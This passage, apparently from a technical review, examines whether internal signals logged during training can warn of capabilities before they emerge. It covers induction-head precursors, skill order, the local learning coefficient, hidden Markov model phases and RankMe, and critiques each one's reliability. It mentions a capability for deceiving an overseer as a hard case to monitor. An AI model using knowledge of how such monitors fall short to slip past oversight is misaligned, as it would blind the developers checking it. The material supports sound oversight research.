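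The order therefore holds across these models, but the proportional rule may not. In the Pythia models, the precursor appeared one to eight checkpoints before the event. Pythia's early checkpoints roughly double in step number each time, so a lead of even two checkpoints puts the event at more than twice the alarm step, well outside the range of 1.11 to 1.36 times. The 80 runs behind the rule all used Howe's own small networks.

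Howe first defined the event as the point when copying reached half of the run's maximum. This definition failed on these models because one Pythia model had an unusually high reading late in training. Suppose copying jumps to 10 nats at step 1,000 and stays there, except for a reading of 25 nats at step 100,000. That one reading raises the halfway mark from 5 to 12.5 nats and moves the event from step 1,000 to step 100,000. The same kind of definition had already failed in the grokking experiments, so Howe switched to fixed thresholds such as 2 nats.

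A definition based on the maximum also can't be used during a run, because the maximum isn't known until the run ends. Aoyama and colleagues date formation by fitting three straight lines to the whole curve, so their definition has a similar limitation. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it records only the first crossing and misses any later decline. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

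The definition of the precursor matters just as much. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counted heads during the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the related model OLMoE, instead of taking the strongest one. The first checkpoint with at least 30 previous-token heads came no earlier than the first with at least three induction heads. In OLMo 1B it came much later, at 117 billion tokens compared with 23 billion. An induction head doesn't need 30 previous-token heads, so this doesn't contradict Howe, but someone who had logged only the counts would have concluded that the precursor comes second.

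Xu also found that the heads responsible for induction change during training. Of all the heads that were in either the first set to pass the test for induction or the final set, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost entirely stopped doing induction by the end of training. A monitor should therefore track the strongest head at each checkpoint, rather than fixed heads chosen from an earlier run or a finished model.

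### The order in which other skills emerge

Most capabilities don't have a precursor as well understood as the previous-token head, but simpler skills might serve as precursors of harder ones. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills emerge in a consistent order. They gave 91 small tasks to checkpoints of ten models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Thirty-eight of the tasks combined simpler ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals.

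They dated each skill to the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%. Copying came early, then simple changes to words, and later translation and multi-step tasks. The rank correlation between two models' skill orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Agreement dropped substantially when they instead dated a skill by a fraction of the model's own best accuracy. The relative definition misleads here too, because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task.

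Simple skills are less reliable precursors than this agreement suggests. In 22 of 76 comparisons (29%), the combined task emerged before at least one of its components, and in three of those it emerged before both. An alarm triggered only after every component had emerged would have come too late in all 22 cases.

Liu and colleagues also used internal signals to predict the accuracy curves of combined tasks they had held out. For each task, they averaged the model's activations just before it gave a correct answer. They predicted each held-out curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar activations. The average squared correlation with the true curve was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was 7 to 20 percentage points.

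Using only simple tasks to make the prediction raised the error to between 19 and 32 points but often changed the squared correlation little. Correlation measures whether two curves have a similar shape, so it can stay high even when the predicted accuracy is far too low or too high. The error is more relevant to an overseer who wants to know when a skill will pass a threshold.

The method also doesn't yet forecast skills. It uses activations from prompts the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at least some of the time. It also uses the other tasks' accuracy at the step it is predicting. Liu and colleagues excluded tasks whose accuracy barely changed, mostly ones that stayed near zero throughout, so their results don't show whether the method would wrongly predict skills the model never learns.

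### Capabilities with no known precursor

To apply Howe's method to a new capability, a team would first need to find its precursor by reverse-engineering small models that already have the capability, as with modular addition. That works for abilities that small models share with large ones, but if an ability first appears in a frontier model, there is no earlier model with that ability to study. Even for induction, Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

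Manufactured negatives raise a similar problem. Howe could block induction because it is known to require repeated text and a second layer. For a capability such as deceiving an overseer, nobody knows which training data to remove, or whether removing it would block the capability or only delay it. If the capability were only delayed, the run would be a poor negative, because an alarm might be early rather than false. Howe suggests that laboratories build a library of blocked runs, which is feasible for abilities with known requirements. But the library would have to consist of smaller models, so it would still be unclear whether their false alarm rate applies to a frontier model.

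## The local learning coefficient: a signal derived from mathematical theory

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a network's current solution is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It is also task-agnostic, since anyone with a checkpoint and some training data can estimate it without knowing how the network performs a particular task. A previous-token score, by contrast, is useful only because researchers had already worked out how induction heads operate.

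### Minima with room around them

Singular learning theory deals with models in which different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, if a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, doubling *a* and halving *b* doesn't change the output, because only the product matters. A minimum of the loss is degenerate if moving the weights in some direction leaves the loss unchanged, or changes it more slowly than in an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. Large networks have many such directions, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how complex the trained network is.

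Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure degeneracy by volume. Let *w*\* be a local minimum, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at *w*\*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Some minima need an extra logarithmic factor.) A lower λ means that more of the nearby weights do almost as well as *w*\*, so the solution is simpler in the sense that it takes less precision to specify.

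Two losses with two weights each show the difference. For *w*₁² + *w*₂², the weights whose loss is within the tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴, which is much flatter near its minimum, the area is about 3.7√ε, so λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the second area is about 120 times the first.

The LLC does not measure steepness. The loss 100*w*₁² + 100*w*₂² has a much narrower valley than *w*₁² + *w*₂², but the area where the loss is below ε still shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is 1 for both. At any ordinary quadratic minimum, λ is half the number of weights.

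The theory also gives a reason to expect sudden changes. After *n* examples, a Bayesian learner favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

*F* = *nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the loss at the region's minimum. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.48 and an LLC of 40. The simple solution wins until *n* reaches about 14,400. After that, the complex one wins, and the learner switches quickly. The loss falls and the LLC rises.

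The theory describes Bayesian inference, but networks learn by gradient descent. Applying it to a training run, with training time in place of the number of examples, relies on an analogy rather than a theorem.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander near *w*\*:

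λ̂ = *n*β × (average of *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*)), with β = 1/ln *n*.

The average is over weights *w* drawn with probability proportional to exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²). The loss term makes weights with low loss more likely, and the γ term keeps them close to *w*\*. To sample them, a program starts at *w*\* and takes many small gradient steps, each with added random noise and a pull back towards *w*\*. Each such sequence of steps is called a chain.

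The formula gives the right answers for the two small examples. If *n*β = 100 and the pull is negligible, the average loss is 0.01 above the minimum for *w*₁² + *w*₂², so λ̂ = 1. For *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ it is 0.005 above, so λ̂ = 0.5.

Lau and colleagues also checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose exact LLC is known from a theorem. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights, although the sampler had to be tuned separately for each size range. This check isn't possible for the networks people use in practice. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the LLC exactly, but only for models with two parameters. It also notes that the sampling method isn't guaranteed to converge.

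### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout training for two models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context regression, which means predicting the next output from examples generated by a hidden linear rule.

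They smoothed each LLC curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off, whether at a peak, at a trough or during a pause in a climb. This divided each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in behaviour and structure:

| Model | Steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts using token positions; learns common three- and four-token sequences |
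| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; use of context improves |
| Language | 17,000 to end | None |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights fall to zero |
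| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same trends continue and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | 320,000 to end | None |

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the stages cover the whole run and any change has to fall in one of them. Changes that occur at the boundaries are better evidence. Removing the language model's information about token positions made almost no difference until about step 900, around the same time that its predictions came closest to two-token statistics. Other changes fit the stages less closely. The previous-token scores, for example, kept rising through the stage in which induction heads formed.

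The LLC revealed boundaries that the loss didn't. In the regression model, the loss clearly showed the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 but not the two later ones. In the language model, none of the four boundaries was clear from the loss. An overseer might care most about the period after step 40,000, when the regression model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusual ones. Standard measures of curvature, based on second derivatives of the loss, revealed only one of that model's four boundaries.

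The stages were also fairly consistent across seeds. All five regression runs had the same five stages. All five language runs had the same first four, but in three of them the last stage split further.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimates the LLC for one attention head at a time, and can also do so using the loss on a chosen kind of data. In the two-layer language model, the heads' curves start out similar, then diverge in ways that depend on the type of head. These curves could help locate a change, but having one for every head and dataset brings back the problem of monitoring many signals.

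### Falling complexity and temporary solutions

The LLC sometimes falls, as it did in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500 and in the regression model after step 40,000. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) found a clearer case in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, where they trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. The LLC rose quickly as the model learned to sort, then stayed flat while the heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. The LLC fell when the heads divided the numbers between them, even without weight decay. The loss on ordinary lists also fell then, so the LLC wasn't the only sign of the change.

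These falls in the LLC do not fit the theory's standard example, which is a switch to a more complex solution. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the falls is an open problem. An alarm triggered only by rising complexity would miss them.

The usual trade-off between simplicity and accuracy fits another case better. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a fixed set of regression tasks. With an intermediate number of tasks, a model first learned a general method that also worked on new tasks, then replaced it with one specialized to the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model learns the general method first because it is simpler and later replaces it because it is less accurate, and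 their LLC estimates support this. A team would want to know about such a change, since the model gets worse at new tasks while improving on its training tasks. But Carroll and colleagues detected the change from the model's outputs and used the LLC to explain it.

### Settings that change the estimate

The LLC's definition has no adjustable settings, but its estimator has several, and all of them can affect the result. According to Lau and colleagues, chains that are too short or steps that are too small make the estimate too low, while steps that are too large can make it too high or make the calculation fail. If the pull γ is too weak, the sampler can drift to a better solution. If it is too strong, it overwhelms the information about the loss.

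Lau and colleagues recommend a pull of 1 to 10 for difficult cases, but Hoogland and colleagues used 100 or more for their language models. They also changed the temperature setting β, calculating *n*β from the batch size of 100 instead of the full number of examples. This made *n*β about 22, whereas the original formula gives about 72,000 for a million examples.

These choices can change what the estimator measures. Suppose *n*β is 22 and γ is 100. A weight that contributes *w*² to the loss should add 0.5 to the LLC, but it adds only 0.15. A weight that contributes 100*w*² adds 0.49. The estimate therefore depends on how steeply the loss rises, which doesn't affect the true LLC.

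Hoogland and colleagues list further choices involved in finding the stages: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure the slope against training steps or their logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must be. The choice of time scale doesn't move peaks and troughs, but it can change whether a pause in a climb counts as a boundary. With three reasonable values each for step size, temperature, pull, chain length, smoothing and tolerance, an analyst has 729 ways to divide one run into stages.

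They reply that once the settings are fixed, a program can find the stages without further human judgement. They also found that some settings, such as the sampler's batch size, hardly mattered. The agreement across seeds makes it unlikely that the main stages are an accident of tuning. But the runs used only one architecture and one dataset per task, so they don't show whether the same settings would work on a different model.

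### Checkpoints away from a minimum

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints aren't at one. If the loss slopes downhill from the current weights, the sampler can drift to weights with a lower loss, which makes the estimate negative even though a true LLC can't be negative.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows how much this matters in five small networks trained on handwritten digits. Cai tried the standard estimator, two versions that replace *L*(*w*\*) with a different reference loss, and a formula based on the variance of the loss, (*n*β)² × Var(*L*), which needs no reference loss. In the two-weight examples, the variance formula gives the same answers as the standard estimator.

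The variance formula has its own problem. Each loss reading comes from a small batch of data, so readings vary even when the weights don't. Cai measured this noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracted it. The averages over the five networks were:

| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: checkpoint's own loss as reference | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
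| Lowest loss in the chain as reference | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss in the final checkpoint's chain as reference | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, noise included | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, noise removed | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance estimate. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks, while the corrected estimate, which removes this noise, rose. The corrected estimate also rose in 19 of 20 combinations of network and sampling radius, but Cai tested only one architecture on one dataset.

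The 77.5% figure doesn't apply to Hoogland and colleagues' results, because they used the average loss rather than its variance. The differences between the rows are more worrying for those results. Under ideal conditions these methods should approach the same number, but here some show complexity rising while others show it falling.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints aren't minima. They report stable estimates when the pull is strong enough, and suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, where the current weights are at a critical point. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) instead treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model. This gives the measurement a meaning away from a minimum, but doesn't make it the LLC that the theorems describe.

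*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring how much nearby weights change the network's outputs instead of its loss. This change is zero at the current weights and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum of it.

Any number that reliably changes before an event can serve as an alarm, even if it isn't the true LLC. But if the estimate isn't the quantity in the theorems, the theory gives less reason to trust it, and it has to be tested on trial runs like any other dashboard signal.

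### Whether the stages need this theory

Critics argue that a more ordinary account explains the stages just as well. A network learns many components, some of which are useful only once others exist. The language model can't learn common three-token sequences until it can use positions, and it can't form a standard induction head without a previous-token head. If each component develops slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, training will appear to have stages even without anything like a Bayesian switch.

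This seems right for the language model's stages, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have shown that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in behaviour. The two accounts are also compatible, because adding a component should usually make a network more complex. The LLC could still be a convenient way to detect such additions when nobody knows what the components are.

The criticism is stronger for large models. If a worrying behaviour depends on thousands of components that develop at different times, their combined effect may be a smooth curve with no plateau. Hoogland and colleagues themselves expect plateaus to separate only large-scale changes, such as learning to use context.

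### Testing the LLC as an advance warning

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues criticize the evidence for the LLC, as they do for progress measures, because it is largely retrospective and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

The published method for finding stages couldn't have given a live warning because it smooths the whole curve, including readings from after each boundary. A live version would have to use only past readings and wait until the curve had been flat for some time. In the language model, the plateau at step 8,500 came before most of the growth in induction heads, so there might have been time for a warning. But a plateau doesn't indicate which ability will develop next, or whether any will.

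The amount of computing required is another obstacle. For the two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues took 4,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, and the full set of checkpoints needed about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Lau and colleagues estimate that a sampling step takes roughly as much computing as a training step, so with equal batch sizes, one reading every 1,000 training steps would take about four times as much computing as the training itself. Using fewer chains cut later language runs to about two hours each on Google's specialized chips. The output-based volume measure may take even less computing, since it needs only a few samples.

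Induction heads would suit a fair test of the local learning coefficient, because Howe's experiments provide a fixed definition of their formation and ways to block it. A team would use old runs to choose the estimator's settings and a live alarm rule, record these choices, and then apply them to new seeds and to runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. It would compare the alarm's lead times with those of the previous-token score, the loss and an alarm set to a fixed training step.

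The negative runs would be the hardest part of the test. A model trained on text without repetition still learns which tokens tend to follow others, and its LLC may well level off once it has. If so, an alarm that fires at any plateau would fire on every negative run. The rule would have to identify a particular plateau or use the LLC of individual heads. Supporting a 5% limit on the false alarm rate would take 59 negative runs without an alarm, which means about 120 hours of sampling at the rate that needs less compute. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC for a one-layer language model, but that provides only one negative run.

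## Comparing many general-purpose measures on the same runs

Most of the studies so far tested one signal, or a few related ones, on their own runs and with their own definition of the event, so their results can't show whether, for example, the LLC does better than the weight norm. Comparing them requires computing many measures on the same checkpoints and dividing every curve into stages in the same way. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, proposed a method for finding the stages, and the largest comparison so far builds on it.

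### From statistics to states

Hu and colleagues computed 14 general statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their norms, averages and variances. They then fitted a hidden Markov model (HMM), which assigns each checkpoint to one of a small number of states. The model assumes that a run moves between states with fixed probabilities and that each state has its own typical statistics:

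P(*s*ₜ = *k* given *s*ₜ₋₁ = *j*) = *A*ⱼₖ

*z*ₜ ~ Normal(μₖ, Σₖ) when *s*ₜ = *k*,

where *s*ₜ is the state at checkpoint *t*, *z*ₜ is the list of statistics, and μₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance for state *k*. Nobody observes the states. A program looks for the values of *A*, μ and Σ that make the recorded statistics most probable.

Suppose a single statistic averages 1 in state A and −1 in state B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At each checkpoint a run has a 5% chance of moving from A to B, and it never moves back. If the run is known to be in A and the next three readings are all −1, the probability that it is in B rises to 28%, then 77%, then 96%. B becomes the more likely state only when the shift lasts beyond a single reading.

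The analyst still has to choose the number of states. Hu and colleagues held out a fifth of their runs and picked the number that scored best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. The penalty matters because, with 14 statistics, each state adds 14 means and 105 variances and covariances.

The method can find familiar training phases without using the loss. In the tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025) fitted a hidden Markov model to weight statistics from a run on modular addition. The model's three states roughly matched memorization, generalization and convergence.

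### Slow and fast routes

Hu and colleagues trained Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 with 40 different seeds. Every run memorized the training pairs in the same first state and reached a low loss in the same later state. The fastest runs went directly between those states, and slower runs passed through one or two others.

The routes differed mainly in the weight norm. On the direct route it fell by 1.68 standard deviations, while on the slower routes it first fell by either 0.59 or 2.08. Hu and colleagues call the fast runs' drop "just right". Three routes are weak evidence for this, because the fastest route would have the middle value a third of the time by chance. Fast runs may also have passed through the state with the 0.59 drop on the way down, but too quickly for it to show up at a checkpoint. On sparse parities, the norm fell on the fast route and rose at first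 on the slow one.

Hu and colleagues then used a regression to predict when each run would converge from the share of its checkpoints in each state. The regression explained 98% of the variance on modular addition and 96% on sparse parities. These figures are partly circular. If a run has 100 checkpoints and enters the last state exactly when it generalizes, the number of checkpoints outside that state is the convergence time. Hu and colleagues say that they aren't forecasting. Their method also scales each statistic by its average over up to 1,000 checkpoints of the run, and that average isn't available early in training.

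The extra states depended on the training recipe. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier took the same route through the states. When Hu and colleagues removed two features that stabilize training, the runs split between different routes. Those that entered the slow state took 7,260 steps on average to converge, compared with 3,530 for those on the fast route. Conversely, adding a normalization layer and using smaller batches made modular addition converge about 30 times faster, and its runs no longer split.

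This is why Hu and colleagues recommend training many seeds. If one run in ten takes an unusual route, the chance that no run takes it is 59% with five seeds but only 1.5% with 40.

### Fifty language-model runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the same method to language models. They added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 steps.

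To find failed runs, they compared the final accuracy of the ten seeds of each model size on four benchmarks. A run counted as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the average on a benchmark. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model were outliers, and they were also the only runs with spikes in the loss. With ten runs, however, this rule can miss failures. If three runs had failed equally badly and the other seven had all scored the same, the three would each have been about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and none would have counted as an outlier.

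Seeds 3 and 4 also stood out in the weight statistics. The other 48 runs moved through the HMM's states in a fixed order. These two seeds entered one state too early, never made the usual next transition, and later fell back to earlier states. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the two runs departed from the usual path long before their benchmark scores fell.

A change in the spread of a weight matrix's singular values looks like a candidate for an alarm. The singular values are the amounts by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. In the outlier runs, their spread first rose by 1.7 standard deviations, then dropped sharply in the transitions that coincided with the fall in accuracy. But this pattern comes from two runs and was picked out afterwards from a longer list of statistics.

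It would also be hard to tell during a run whether a state had come too early. Even without the outliers, the 410-million-parameter model entered that state at step 35,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 24,000, so some healthy runs must also have entered it very early. When van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final accuracy from the states in an unfinished run, they needed at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of training.

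With the complete runs, the states explained 99% of the variance in the 410-million-parameter model's final accuracy. This figure overstates how informative the states are, because the regression has only ten runs and up to five state counts. Even meaningless counts would explain about 44% on average. Seed 4 alone accounts for about four-fifths of the explained variation, so any statistic that set seed 4 apart would also have explained most of the variance.

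More promisingly, the states carried over between model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted HMMs to the smaller models and used them to label the 410-million-parameter model's checkpoints. Labels from the 31-, 70- and 160-million models explained 96% to 97% of the variance, but labels from the 14-million model explained only 18%. A laboratory might therefore define its states on small runs and apply them to a large one. This doesn't show that it could predict the large run's final score, because van der Wal and colleagues fitted the regression to the large model's own final scores.

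### Fifty-three measures and two tasks

An HMM that combines fourteen statistics can show that the weights changed, but not which statistic was the most useful. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* (ICML 2026) fits HMMs to the curves of 53 separate task-agnostic measures and scores each measure by its recovery quality, meaning how well the resulting states reproduce the actual phases of training. The measures come from a model's parameters, internal representations or outputs.

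The two test tasks are modular addition and a new multilingual version of it. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, built a task of this kind by giving each of two languages its own tokens for the numbers 0 to 112 and training one transformer on both. The ICML study also varies how much data each language gets, which controls how far apart the transitions are. This probably works because networks generalize sooner when they see more of the pairs, as Golwala's networks did.

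All 53 measures recovered the phases less well when the transitions overlapped. Validation accuracy, the model's score on held-out examples, also recovered them less well, even though it is the most direct record of what the model has learned. According to the study, this may be a sign that the HMM method itself has limits.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose accuracy in each of two languages follows the S-curve used earlier, which takes 439 steps to climb from 10% to 90%. If the midpoints are 4,000 steps apart, average accuracy stays near 50% for thousands of steps, and an HMM can easily assign that plateau its own state. If they are less than about 263 steps apart, the average climbs without slowing down in the middle. An HMM of this kind models the readings in each state as scattered around a fixed level, but when the midpoints are this close, average accuracy doesn't settle at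 any level during the middle phase.

A low score on overlapping transitions therefore doesn't prove that a measure carries no information. Tracking accuracy in each language separately would show two clear curves, but this requires knowing in advance that there are two skills to separate. General-purpose measures are supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Large language models acquire many skills in close succession, so the overlapping case is probably more realistic.

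### Three winners out of 53

Prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and the LLC were the three measures most consistently among the best. Prediction entropy is the model's uncertainty about its answer, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. It is 4.7 nats if the model spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers, 0.7 if it splits it evenly between two, and 0 if it puts all its probability on one. PCA effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially.

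There are plausible reasons for all three to do well. A network that starts to generalize should become more certain about new pairs. An addition circuit needs two directions per frequency, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so a circuit with five frequencies uses about ten. Riemenschneider and Frank found an effective rank of 8 to 10 for the answers in their trained networks. Memorized answers should use more directions and require a more complex solution, which would raise the LLC.

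But such reasons are easy to think of once the ranking is known, and a good rank for the weight norm would have been just as easy to explain. There are also reasons on the other side. When Riemenschneider and Frank trained networks on addition alone, the two languages' answers occupied closely overlapping sets of directions, so learning a second language might hardly change the effective dimension.

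Picking the best three of 53 measures introduces a selection effect. If all 53 were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the top one would score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, but its expected advantage on a new task would be zero.

The second task gives some protection against chance results, because luck on one task shouldn't carry over to the other. How much protection it gives depends on what counts as near the top. If the two rankings were unrelated, we would expect 0.17 measures to be in the top three on both tasks, so finding three would be very surprising. Finding three in the top ten on both would be unremarkable, because we would expect 1.9.

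The two tasks are also both modular addition, so a measure that happens to suit circuits made of waves should do well on both even if it is useless for language. The 53 measures are also unlikely to be independent. For instance, different measures of the size of the weights would rise and fall in the rankings together. A stronger test would apply the three top-ranked measures, with their settings fixed, to a task with a different mechanism, such as the formation of induction heads.

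### Which measure moves first

Recovering a phase is also different from giving warning of it, since a measure that moves together with accuracy can do the first perfectly.

Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, compared the timing of five measures. In the February 2026 version, five transformers of different sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, each learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. Billa dated a skill to the first checkpoint at which accuracy rose above 10% and stayed above it for at least five checkpoints. This gave 120 events, though Billa estimates the number of independent events at about 40.

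To see which curve moved first, Billa took the changes in each measure and in performance from one checkpoint to the next, then shifted one series against the other to find the best match. A measure counted as a precursor if the match was best with the measure ahead and the correlation was above 0.3 in size. These are the rates and costs that Billa gives for the smallest model:

| Measure | What it captures | Seconds per checkpoint | Cases in which it moved first |
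|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Directions used by the activations on a task | 1 | 86% |
| Fisher effective rank | Directions used by the gradients of single examples | 85 | About 62% |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety among the gradients of batches | 15 | About 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | Steepest curvature of the loss | 30 | 17% |
| LLC | Complexity of the solution | 11 | 0% |

RankMe is another kind of effective dimension. It divides the singular values of the activations by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the result. Three directions used equally give a RankMe of 3, while three used in the proportions 8:1:1 give 1.9. RankMe's median lead over accuracy was about 700 steps.

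RankMe did worse in larger models, moving first in 87.5% of cases at 1.8 million parameters, 37.5% at 7.4 million and 25% at 25 million. Billa attributes the decline to easy tasks, which larger models learn within a few hundred steps, while RankMe is collapsing for every task at once. For the four hard tasks, Billa gives rates of 100%, 100%, 75% and 75% across the four models, from smallest to largest. The two figures for the 25-million-parameter model are inconsistent, because moving first on three of the four hard tasks would already put the rate for all eight tasks at 37.5% or higher.

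Billa found similar results with other correlation cutoffs and with a 50% accuracy threshold. Every model learned every task at every level, so the study has no negative control and can't show how often RankMe moves when no skill follows. RankMe was also little help in predicting which skill would come next. When two tasks swapped order between model sizes, its early value predicted the direction of the swap only 26% of the time, which is worse than chance.

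The rates at the bottom of the table are less reliable than those at the top. Billa's list of compute requirements includes the Hessian and gradient covariance only for Pythia models, so the rates for those two measures may not come from the same model as the others. The gradient covariance also covers only the first 50,000 parameters.

The LLC's zero result depends heavily on its settings. Billa used a pull of 10,000, far above the 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues used for difficult cases. By the formula behind the earlier example, with *n*β at 200, a weight that contributes *w*² to the loss would add 0.02 to the estimate instead of 0.5. Repeated estimates agreed closely, which shows only that the number is stable. Billa's result is evidence against this version of the LLC as an early warning. It doesn't conflict with the LLC's high rank in the ICML study, because a measure can rank high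 there without moving early.

RankMe's lead over behaviour did not hold in ordinary language models. It changed after behaviour in Pythia 160M, and the results were mixed in Pythia 410M. Billa suggests that the lead depends on test prompts resembling the training data, which is hard to arrange for a model trained on general text. The prompt sets were also small, with as few as 16 examples.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that RankMe follows the same broad curve in Pythia and OLMo models of up to 12 billion parameters, collapsing early and then rising. They link the rise to the memorization of short word sequences. This shared pattern could help to spot an abnormal run, but it can't show when a particular skill appears, because the early collapse looks much the same whether the skill appears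 at step 4,000 or step 40,000.

### Cheap measures and expensive ones

These comparisons support logging the measures that need little compute. Prediction entropy takes almost no extra compute, because evaluating a model already produces the probabilities it uses. RankMe needs one pass over 200 examples. At the speeds in Billa's study, measuring 206 checkpoints of the smallest model for one task would take about 3 minutes with RankMe, 38 minutes with the LLC and nearly 5 hours with the Fisher rank. Entropy and effective dimension ranked alongside the LLC in the ICML study, and RankMe did better than the LLC in Billa's.

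Even a measure that takes little compute can produce many signals to monitor. RankMe as Billa uses it requires examples of each skill, so monitoring 50 skills means tracking 50 signals, and nobody can collect examples of a skill they haven't thought of.

The LLC has one advantage as evidence, because researchers in singular learning theory had singled it out years before the ICML study. Its high rank can therefore be judged as a test of one measure. If the ranking were random, the LLC would have a 3 in 53 chance, or 5.7%, of reaching the top three on one task, while some other measures would have to fill the remaining places. Researchers also had earlier reasons to be interested in entropy and effective dimension, but the same was true of many of the 53 measures, and the poor ranks go unexplained.

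The multilingual task could provide what all these comparisons lack, which is runs where a transition never happens. A team could give one language plenty of data and the other too little to generalize, as in Nanda and colleagues' smallest training sets, then count how often entropy, effective dimension or the LLC falsely signals a second transition. The team would have to check that learning the first language doesn't help the model generalize in the second.

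## Predicting how well a run will end: theory-based measures against plain telemetry

The signals compared so far were meant to identify phases within a run, but developers also use internal signals to predict how good the finished network will be. Prediction is easier to study because every finished run has a final score, so researchers don't have to wait for rare events. The experiments are therefore much larger, and they make it possible to directly compare theory-based measures with telemetry, the numbers that a training program can log with little overhead as it runs.

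### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Learning theory offers many complexity measures, and a low value should mean that a network has a small generalization gap, meaning it does nearly as well on new examples as on its training examples. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image-recognition networks. The main analysis used 2,187 networks, one for each combination of three options for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width.

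They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which checks every pair of networks to see whether the one with the higher value also has the larger gap:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

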